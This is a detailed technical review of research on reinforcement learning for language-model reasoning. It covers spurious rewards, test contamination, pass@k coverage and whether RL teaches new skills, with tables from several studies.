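Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, they gave Llama the missing habits through SFT on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the RL. This time, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

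The controls make this a strong experiment. SFT on solutions with empty reasoning, or with filler as long as the real reasoning, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. SFT on solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as SFT on correct ones, so Llama needed a way of searching rather than correct answers to learn from. When SFT taught all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

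This supports the idea that RL works on existing habits, but a short round of SFT was enough to teach them, so they need not come from pretraining. The team got a similar result by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in the four habits. Qwen's habits also changed during RL. At first it wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and later it tried one combination after another until one worked.

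Liu and colleagues found that pretraining content mattered in the same way for ordinary mathematics. They gave Llama-3.2-3B extra pretraining and then applied the same RL to each version.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Average of five tests before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With extra pretraining on mathematical documents | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With mathematical documents, then question-and-answer text | 0.1 | 20.7 |

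The version that gained most from RL had the lowest score beforehand, possibly because the template did not suit it. A base model's score can therefore be a poor guide to what RL will bring out.

### RL settles on one format

Outsiders do not know exactly what is in Qwen's pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. The data included three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format: short Python programs in TinyGSM, code in a different style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary English in OpenMathInstruct2. The team then trained the models with RL on GSM8K questions and tracked which format each answer used.

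The answers soon converged on a single format. In one small model, this happened within the first pass through the questions, just as accuracy rose the most. With a stronger KL penalty, some answers stayed in another format, and final accuracy was about the same.

RL sometimes favoured a more accurate format over the most common one. Before RL, one small model gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but it ended up using TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, RL settled on that format instead, even though TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at the start, and the final model was worse. RL can therefore reinforce a less accurate format if the model saw enough of it in pretraining. The result also depended on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters settled on English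 solutions, its rarest format before RL, while a smaller one with the same pretraining data had settled on TinyGSM.

Choosing a format does not explain the whole gain, because RL also improved a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, where there was no other format to choose. As the model's accuracy rose, its answers followed TinyGSM's conventions more closely, down to the choice of quotation marks. Some of that improvement may come from the same kind of selection at a finer level, but it could also include better reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two.

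### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If RL only had to bring out a good habit, it might work even when rewards don't depend on which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
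|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | Those that match the base model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. In other model families, random, incorrect and format rewards did not help, with few exceptions. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse with these rewards, and OLMo models improved substantially only with correct answers.

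Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and made up its output, since it could not run code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After RL with any of the weak or wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and most of its gain from RL came from no longer writing code. RL on these models seems to have favoured whichever habit worked, as in most of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

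GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should raise and lower each answer's probability equally on average. Shao and colleagues found that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has passed the clipping limit in either direction, only updates that move it back towards its old value count. These upward and downward corrections usually offset each other, but not for a token that is already very likely.

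*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changes to a token's probability are limited to 20% in each direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so upward pushes always count. It can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, and then only upward pushes count, so on balance the token becomes even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so its probability drifts little. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, whether or not it is right.

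When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the model's output, without drawing useful information from the reward.

Incorrect rewards are not random, so they need a different explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. An answer also had to be complete and readable to earn the reward, so the model was partly being rewarded for format.

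### Memorised tests and weak baselines

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, even though the part it was given often left out the actual question. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

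They then built a test of randomly generated arithmetic problems, with 5 or 10 steps, that no model could have memorised. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until it scored higher than the best of 16 tries by the same model before RL. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most slight gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

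This is good evidence that spurious rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general, but it does not prove that memory explains the whole gain on MATH500. Long sums with many decimal places differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. But Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME are consistent with Wu's. On the 2024 exams, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 exams, written after the models' training data ended, the weak and wrong rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

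*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to identify which layers of the network retrieve memorised answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it is trying to explain.

A weak baseline also made the gains look larger. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without a template. Shao and colleagues' own blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's score by 19.4 points before any RL training. Both results are for the same model on MATH500, and they give a rough idea of how much the baseline mattered.

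| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (default template) | 49.4 |
| First sentence about using Python | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant prompt | about 69 |
| No template | 69.0 |
| RL with random rewards | 70.8 |
| RL with correct rewards | 78.5 |

The figures come from different teams with slightly different settings, so a gap of a point or two is not meaningful. Training with random rewards raised scores about as much as changing the prompt did, while training with correct rewards raised them roughly another 8 to 10 points. Shao and colleagues state in the February 2026 version of their abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they now recommend that researchers run spurious rewards as a control.

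### How much of a gain a habit can explain

Finding a habit in a base model does not show that it accounts for what RL achieved. Suppose a model uses one method in a share s of its answers, with accuracy a, and another method in the rest, with accuracy b. Its overall accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If training only changes s, overall accuracy can't exceed that of the better method unless the model also learns which method suits which question. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the formula gives 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches its actual score. Using code every time, with no improvement in the code, would raise this to 60.9%. That accounts for 11.5 of the 29.1 points the model gained from correct rewards. Forcing the model to use Python raised its score by 15.0 points, about half of the gain from correct rewards.

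The rest must come from other habits, a better choice between methods, or better reasoning within them. Correct and random rewards had opposite effects on how often the model used code. Before training, it used code on 325 of the 500 test problems. After 150 steps with random rewards it used code on 410, but with correct rewards it did so on only 237, because its solutions in ordinary language had become more accurate. Correct rewards also still helped when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python.

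The same calculation for R1-Zero would require knowing how often the base model's reflective answers were correct. If they were correct 75% of the time on AIME problems, making every answer reflective could explain nearly all of the improvement from RL, but at 20% it would explain very little. A few quoted examples of "aha" and "wait" are not enough to estimate that accuracy.

Short training runs are another reason for caution, because they probably exaggerate the role of existing habits. A habit that is already common can spread within a few dozen steps, after which any further improvement has to come from other sources. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps and limited their conclusion to the amounts of compute common in open research, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

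Results on Qwen do not necessarily apply to other models. The same memorised problems may have inflated other findings based on Qwen2.5, including the large gains on MATH500 from training only 13 parameters. Llama's poor results do not show that RL is weak either, since a little SFT or different pretraining changed them.

### Verdict

The claim was partly right. Base models show self-checking before RL, the habits they start with strongly affect how much RL improves them, and for one family of models even random rewards raised test scores. But the word "only" was wrong, because Llama acquired the habits it needed from SFT, and correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math more than prompts or random rewards did. It is still unsettled how much of R1-Zero's improvement came from habits already in its base model.

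## The claim that RL solves no problem the base model could not

If RL mostly strengthens habits a model already has, it may make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's coverage (pass@k at large k) before and after RL, even if they don't know what the pretraining data contained.

### Grade-school mathematics in 2024

Havrilla and colleagues did this in March 2024, six months before o1, with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K's word problems, usually with a reward that depended only on the final answer. One method was PPO, an RL algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Another was expert iteration, which is closer to SFT. The model answered each training question 96 times, a program threw out wrong answers and duplicates, and the researchers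 fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

The table shows the share of test questions each model solved with a single answer built from its most probable tokens, and the share it solved with 96 random tries.

| Training | 7B, one answer | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, one answer | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
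| Full SFT, then PPO | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |
| Expert iteration, starting with the SFT model's answers | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
| Half as much SFT | 36% | 76% | – | – |
| Half as much SFT, then PPO | 43% | 80% | – | – |

Expert iteration did better than PPO at both sizes. It also raised the smaller model's pass@96, a measure of coverage, from 72% to 80%. But a copy with half as much SFT reached 76%, so about half of the increase only restored variety that the longer SFT had removed. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that RL had found little that light SFT would not have found with the same number of tries. They also wrote that most models of similar size came within 3% of the best pass@96, but their figures are more spread out, from 71% to 81% for the smaller models.

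They blamed weak exploration. Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds and PPO after about 60,000 rollouts, and more detailed rewards did not help, which suggested that the models had quickly run out of new solutions to try. R1-Zero was later trained on almost 90 times as many rollouts as PPO had used before it stopped improving.

Their results without SFT fit this explanation less well. With two worked examples in its prompt, the larger model solved 27% of the problems within 96 tries, and RL raised this to 83%. The smaller model went from 22% to 45% with expert iteration and 50% with PPO. Part of the gain probably came from learning the expected format, since the larger model initially scored only 3% with a single answer, less than the smaller one. Even so, RL brought the larger model's coverage almost to that of full SFT without using the training set's written solutions.

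### The base model catches up

A year later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader case. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR, on six sets of mathematics problems. They also compared models for programming and for questions about images. On the hardest mathematics tests, each model got 1,024 tries per problem. The mathematics models had gone straight from pretraining to RL, so SFT could not have narrowed their answers beforehand.

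The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, two of the strongest RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by up to nearly 30 points at first but also fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of that exam's 30 problems at least once. After RL with another recipe, SimpleRL, it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it, and only one of the 20 was a problem it hadn't solved before.

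RL can make a model much better when it gets one try at each problem but worse when it gets many, even with a set of only two problems. Suppose the base model solves one problem with a chance of 0.30 per try and the other with a chance of 0.02, and RL changes these chances to 0.95 and 0.0005. The average pass@k for the two problems is then as follows.

| Tries | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
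| 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at the seventh try. By then the RL-trained model has almost certainly solved the easier problem and has little to gain from further tries, while the base model still has a fair chance of solving the harder one. The RL-trained model is better for someone who asks a question once, but anyone who can check answers automatically, for example by running code, might prefer the base model and a few hundred tries. The RL-trained model can still solve the harder problem, and with 10,000 tries it would do so 99% of the time.

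Yue and colleagues then looked for signs that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | question and earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and 2 means it is, on average, as unsure as someone calling a coin toss. The base model gave the RL-trained model's answers low perplexities, similar to those it gave its own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model already contained all the reasoning the RL-trained model used.

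This test can't support such a broad conclusion. It covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a few unlikely but decisive steps can barely raise it. If the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1% each, its perplexity is less than 5% higher than if it had predicted those ten with certainty. Yet its chance of choosing all ten is one in 10^20. The lists of solved problems are better evidence because they come from actual sampling.

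### Does the algorithm matter?

The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO. On 821 held-out problems from the same collection, the base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. The six trained models had a pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1%, but their pass@256 stayed close to the base model's, between 67.0% and 69.7%.

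Longer training with GRPO then reduced it.

| Steps of GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model's score rose about 3 points with one try but fell more than 4 points with 256. Yue and colleagues tried several remedies. Coverage rose slightly when they sampled 32 rollouts per question instead of 8, and when they sampled the trained model's answers more randomly, but it stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty made coverage at 128 tries much worse, although it might have been expected to preserve the base model's variety.

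Distillation, in which a small model learns by SFT from a stronger model's answers, gave the opposite result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of tries. So a model of this size can gain coverage after pretraining, and the obstacle must be how RL finds solutions. However, R1's solutions may not have come from RL, since its base model was almost 100 times larger than the student.

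Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR, and left open whether much more training could let a model solve problems its base model could not. They suggested trying better exploration and tasks in which a model acts over many turns.

### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce much of the same gain. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) without changing any weights. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, for example, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

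This differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, because temperature works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six different answers of 0.1 each, or with B, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power makes it choose B 98% of the time, because the method favours openings that lead to a highly probable answer.

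No one can list every possible answer, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary sampling. A base model using this sampler came close to its GRPO-trained version on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming test, while giving more varied answers.

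The sampler uses no reward, so the base model must already have given relatively high probability to many of the right answers. That explains a large part of RL's gain on one try for these models. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because a method that favours the base model's most confident answers doesn't test what RL might find among the less likely ones.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project by researchers at Nvidia, attributed the earlier results to short training runs on a single subject. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's answers through SFT and trained it with RL for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the resulting model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had.

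Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked this in *The Invisible Leash* with more tries (8,192 for the mathematics problems and up to 16,384 for some puzzles). Many of the apparent breakthroughs disappeared. In one set of dice puzzles, the starting model solved none in 4 tries, 36% in 256 and all of them in 8,192. ProRL solved 18% in one try and all of them in 32. Needing so many fewer tries is a huge improvement for a user, but the starting model could already solve every puzzle in the set.

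ProRL kept a lead on three kinds of puzzle, up to the largest number of tries reported. One involved colouring a network of 20 points so that no two connected points match. On other tasks the base model came out ahead. In puzzles about counting legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one try but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also compared results problem by problem, so that gains and losses could not cancel out. The table covers mathematics, programming, science, facts and puzzles for every model except OLMo-2, which they tested only on mathematics.

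| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of this turnover is luck, because a problem that a model solves once in a few thousand tries may be solved in one test and not in the next. But luck should produce gains and losses about equally often. If each change were a coin toss, a gap as large as OLMo-2's would appear about one time in seven, and one as large as ProRL's almost never.

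These models had little room to gain in mathematics. All of them had been through other post-training before RL, and several could already solve every AIME 2025 problem when given thousands of tries, so RL could reduce their coverage but hardly increase it. The 14-billion-parameter models also lost far fewer problems than ProRL did, so the results don't imply that larger models will lose coverage in the same way.

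The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of questions with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, an RL method. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems in one try and the SFT model solved 36.0%. With 256 tries, the base model solved 63%, the SFT model 67% and the DAPO model 55%. As in Yue and colleagues' test of distillation, learning from written solutions increased coverage, while RL reduced it.

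### Lucky guesses

Given enough tries, a model can also get AIME problems right by guessing. Each answer is one of only 1,000 whole numbers, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 tries and a 99.97% chance within 8,192. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 93% of the problems when given 8,192 tries at each, and the trained model solved 83%. These figures can't show which model could solve more problems by reasoning.

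Guessing may also favour the base model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that, in every comparison they ran, the RL-trained model gave fewer different final answers to the same question than the base model did. A model that guesses many different numbers will hit the right one by accident more often than a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with the RL-trained DAPO-32B on the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but DAPO-32B stayed ahead on the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam came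 out after the base model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is

μ = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

In a large group of rollouts, GRPO gives those with sound reasoning an average advantage of

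(a − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(a − b)/σ,

and those with unsound reasoning an average advantage of −p(a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the two advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. So whenever sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, GRPO makes it more common on the training questions. But this explains only how RL strengthens sound reasoning that the model already produces. If p is zero, there is none to strengthen.

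The evidence for the stricter measure has weak points. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, although it checked each solution several times and the researchers read some of the hardest cases. The judge had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as false steps, which may have counted against the base model, whose AIME 2024 answers average about 1,200 tokens, against 6,900 for DAPO-32B, according to Wu, Xuan and colleagues. The advantage also did not extend to every test. RL made little difference on MATH500 and the AMC 2023 contest, and none on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training covered only mathematics questions with whole-number answers.

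Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results either. They read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed easily guessed problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six clear cases and the RL-trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing therefore casts doubt on the AIME comparisons at thousands of tries, but much less on the general pattern.

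### Why coverage shrinks

Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that ideal training with a KL penalty and a right-or-wrong reward, which reweights the base model's answers, never lowers the chance of solving a problem. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, a chance of 0.02 would rise to 0.13. The fall from 0.02 to 0.0005 in the example of the crossing curves must therefore come from a difference between real and ideal training. Real training samples a few rollouts per question, and each update changes weights that the model also uses for every other question.

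Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the loss to updates on problems that the model can already solve. For a problem with chance p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

With 256 tries, this rate is 256 when p is close to zero, about 1.5 when p is 0.02, and less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. If even one of eight rollouts is right, the best guess for p is around 1/8, and more training on that problem can add practically nothing to pass@256. The training can still make the model repeat its most common solutions and produce fewer of the rarer ones that other problems might need.

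To measure how much training is wasted in this way, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

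Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, so the average fell. The gains alone are weak evidence of new ability. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and may then solve the problem in the next test even if its ability has not changed.

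In a second, more informative experiment, the team updated the model only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. When they updated it on problems with more successes, coverage tended to fall, and to fall further as the number of successes rose. Ordinary GRPO does not update the model on a group in which every rollout fails, so the team used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer. The model never saw a correct solution to these problems. Training only made it less likely to repeat its failed attempts, which left more probability for other attempts.

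They built a training method on this finding, which gives most of its weight to unsolved problems. On all four of their tests, the method kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level, while GRPO fell below it. The method's lead over the base model was 0.4 points or less on three of the tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% to the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. These results are good evidence that RL need not reduce coverage, but they only weakly support the claim that it can add much.

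### Different starting points, and help from a teacher

Other researchers have suggested that SFT is what narrows a model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. When they applied RL directly to these copies, pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose substantially. For a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%. When they used SFT first, the SFT greatly increased pass@32 and the RL that followed slightly reduced it. They concluded that RL sharpens only when it comes after SFT.

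This seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models had skipped SFT and still lost coverage. The number of tries may explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and some of Yue's base models needed hundreds to overtake the RL-trained models. The Qwen2.5 models may also have seen many questions with worked answers in pretraining, which would have had much the same effect as SFT. And a model that has seen so little text solves few problems, so it has much more room to improve than Qwen2.5. Direct RL helped less on the harder MATH problems, and some runs on the earliest copies did not improve at all.

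SFT with about 23 different solutions per question gave better coverage than direct RL at 8 and 32 tries. As in the studies of larger models, training on varied solutions helped coverage more than searching for them through RL.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined SFT with RL. They first gave each model 256 tries at every training question to find which questions it could barely solve and which it could not solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 10 questions that had taken the model a little over 32 tries and to 10 just beyond the 256-try limit. The researchers briefly trained the model on these solutions with SFT, then ran GRPO on questions of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times.

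Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models together failed to solve 538 test problems. After training, they solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others, a far better balance of gains and losses than in any of Wu, Xuan and colleagues' comparisons.

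Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to check solutions to AIME problems, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500 with one try per problem. A length limit or a formatting problem may well have stopped it from giving answers it could work out. Part of the increase in coverage could then come from learning to finish within the limit. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a teacher can help.

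Even if the gain is real, it does not show what RL can do alone, because the teacher's solutions may have introduced methods the model lacked. But each cycle used only about 20 of the teacher's solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses. A few examples may be enough to give RL something to reinforce on problems the model would otherwise never solve during training.

### Verdict

The claim held only in part for standard RLVR. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, RL made success on one try much more common, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many tries, usually stayed level or fell. The drops in coverage are too consistent across subjects and research groups for lucky guesses to explain them all. However, RL-trained models solved some problems that the same model before RL had not solved in hundreds or thousands of tries.

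The claim that RL cannot, even in principle, exceed the base model's limits has failed. Ideal reweighting of the base model's outputs can turn a negligible chance of success into a good one, and coverage rose when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed. Researchers have not settled how far RL can extend coverage without a teacher. The gains so far are small or depend on doubtful baselines. Finding a model's limits also takes a very large number of tries, and on the AIME that many tries let the model guess the answers.

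## The claim that RL teaches no new skills

Coverage shows which problems a model can solve but not how it solves them, so it cannot settle whether RL teaches a new skill. *DeepSeekMath* made the claim about skills in February 2024, when it reported no improvement in "fundamental capabilities" after RL. If that is true of RL in general, a model that lacks a skill before RL should still lack it afterwards.

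Public models are poorly suited to testing whether RL teaches new skills, because outsiders cannot fully check their pretraining data. If Qwen solves a new kind of problem after RL, that data may already have included thousands of similar solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement about RL to this problem. They and other researchers have therefore turned to invented tasks, where they can control what the model knows before applying RL.

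### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what a function did from its name.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definition of one function at a time and worked out its output for various strings. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct answers, with the definitions deleted from the prompts so that it had to remember what each function did.

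In the second stage, the model had to apply one function to the output of another, without seeing either definition. For example, func_16 removes repeated adjacent letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If the outer function repeats a string three times, the right answer is "tiheastiheastiheas". The model received a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only some of the functions in this stage and tested the model on combinations of the others.

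They used the same problems to compare RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning is a strong baseline, since a similar method, expert iteration, did better than RL in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
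| Imitation on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also helped with longer combinations. Accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1% to about 15%, although the training problems had never combined more than two. On five functions, a model trained by RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one try and by about 25 points with 1,024. On one or two functions, its lead shrank as the number of tries rose, as Yue and colleagues had found with public models. The same training run can therefore look like sharpening on easy problems and like a new ability on hard ones. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the results, because the answers are strings of letters.

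The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then trained it with RL only on the string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. RL on single functions raised accuracy only to about 20%, and a model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

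It is less certain what RL taught in this experiment. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. Afterwards no answer ignored it, and most of the remaining mistakes concerned a single function. But Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary code. It had also just been trained on 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to look for only one. RL may have partly restored a general skill that the first stage had suppressed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe raise a related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), that a large pretrained model may already contain patterns of composition for RL to amplify.

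### A model with a known past

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on a made-up system of rewriting rules. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more short strings, and each string can contract back into its letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these steps, each applying one rule.

For RL, the researchers started with a single letter, expanded it repeatedly, and asked the model to contract the result back to that letter. With the rules q → nd, s → iq and a → qs, the string "ndiq" takes three steps:

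ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The model earned a reward if its steps followed the required format and ended in the right letter, whether or not the steps obeyed the rules. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. To solve them, the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "qiq" to "a", or replacing "nd" and "iq" in the same step.

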